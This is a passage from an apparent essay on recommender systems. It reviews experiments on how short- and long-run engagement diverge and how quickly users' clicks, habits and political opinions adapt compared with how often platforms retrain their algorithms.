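The exceptions mostly concern quality, and some of them help the defence:

- Facebook removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month they were more active than others, but after two years they were less active.
- YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, then recovered and was higher than in the comparison group after three months.
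- Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

In each case, what kept people on the platform for longer was also what they would plausibly have chosen. The conflict was between short-run and long-run engagement, and a platform that cared about the long run would have an interest in resolving it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports an experiment on a short-video platform in which reported satisfaction and watch time both rose when engineers trained the recommender on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires. However, the test lasted only seven days, and Sigerson and colleagues note that the size of an effect often changes after the first few days.

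People who use social media most seem to like its algorithms more. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans polled preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% algorithmic ones. They may use social media a lot because the algorithm suits them, or they may have grown used to the algorithm. The pattern may not hold everywhere. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, people who had chosen the chronological feed used X slightly more often than the rest.

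This defence answers the charge that platforms ignore quality better than the charge that they exploit habits, because someone who returns every day and regrets it counts as a success. The listener who keeps accepting distracting songs in Shirali's model of inconsistent preferences would look loyal in any retention data. Retention also leaves out harm to other people, such as when a satisfied user comes away from the feed more hostile to them. Few platforms have run enough long experiments to know how common reversals are.

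The goals of recommenders and their users therefore partly overlap, to a degree that depends on the content and the time horizon. The overlap is reasonably large for entertainment over a year and smallest for political posts judged by a single week's replies.

### How quickly people change their clicks

People can change what they click on within minutes if they believe the algorithm has changed. In the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose every song at random, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from better or worse recommendations. Before the second session, but not the first, some participants learned what the algorithm would supposedly pay attention to.

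After excluding people with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme values, the researchers analysed 657 participants. Those who thought the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes gave 11.7 of them on average, and those who thought it mainly used listening time gave 6.4. The ratio is about 1.8, slightly below the 1.9 in the paper's summary. People who heard nothing about the algorithm fell in between, which suggests they brought assumptions from services such as Spotify.

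A second comparison tested whether people were acting to improve their later recommendations. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought they were helping to study the general public's taste. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds. They also listened to each song for less time, so they gave up some listening to teach the algorithm.

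Participants who expected recommendations also used the player's other controls more, although nobody had told them that these counted. This suggests they weren't just doing what the researchers seemed to want. Participants over 35 responded too, though mainly with likes and dislikes, while younger ones relied more on quick skips. In a survey afterwards, some people said they used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

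Most of this behaviour helps an algorithm learn, as expected if the two sides share a goal. But people who hide songs they like, to avoid getting too many of them, make the algorithm's data less accurate. The experiment can't show how long either response takes on a real platform, where nobody announces a change and people have to work it out from their feed.

For clicks, then, users who know the rule can adapt faster than the platform. If a platform retrained once a day, they could adjust fully between two updates, which is the fast-population regime. A feed can react within seconds by applying a rule it has already learned. According to Lerman, TikTok predicts what new users will watch within seconds of their first session. But the laboratory experiments with adaptive machines showed that a system that reacts instantly can still adapt more slowly than its users if its rule changes slowly.

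### Habits, opinions and the pace of retraining

Habits change much more slowly. The experts at the workshop estimated that a ranking change takes about a month to have half its long-term effect on how many people use a social media platform each day. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, 15% of it appears after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. Stray and colleagues put the usual adjustment time at about three months, so they think their six-month experiment probably captured the long-run effects.

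Some habits take longer to change. When the music service Pandora changed how many advertisements it played, the effects after a year could be more than twice as large as after two months. With a half-life of one month, three quarters of the effect would have appeared within two months. Users' first response can also be larger than the lasting one. At Pinterest, adding badges raised daily use by 7% at first, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%.

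If users' habits adjust with a half-life of a month, a recommender that retrained daily would update about 30 times while users made half of their adjustment, and one that retrained weekly would update about four times. The fast-algorithm regime therefore applies to habits unless a platform retrains only every few weeks. Outsiders often can't check this for a particular platform because, as Gauthier and colleagues point out, the platform can change its algorithm at any time without announcing it.

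Engineers also redesign recommenders faster than users' habits settle. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. A platform that wanted to lead its users, as in the model by Zrnic and colleagues, would have to wait for them to adapt before judging a new setting. After two weeks, it would see less than a third of the long-term effect on daily use. This usually doesn't matter much if the early and long-term effects have the same sign, but in Facebook's clickbait experiment they had opposite signs.

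How fast opinions change depends on the kind of opinion. When Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile posts, people felt less angry while using the feed, but the difference was no longer significant in a survey the day after the experiment. Feelings towards the other party moved by about two degrees within a week. At that pace, they would have moved more than 50 degrees in six months, but the longer experiment found a change of 1.5. The effect therefore probably levels off early, although the two experiments changed feeds in different ways.

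Users' views on policy and current events changed within seven weeks of switching on X's algorithm, but their party loyalty didn't change detectably. A summary by the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to change. A recommender that retrains daily or weekly adapts faster than any of these opinions change, but not faster than passing moods.

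The pace is also far slower than in the example with two news readers, whose opinions moved a fifth of the way to an extreme with each item they read. For such a model to describe real users, each step would have to represent months of reading.
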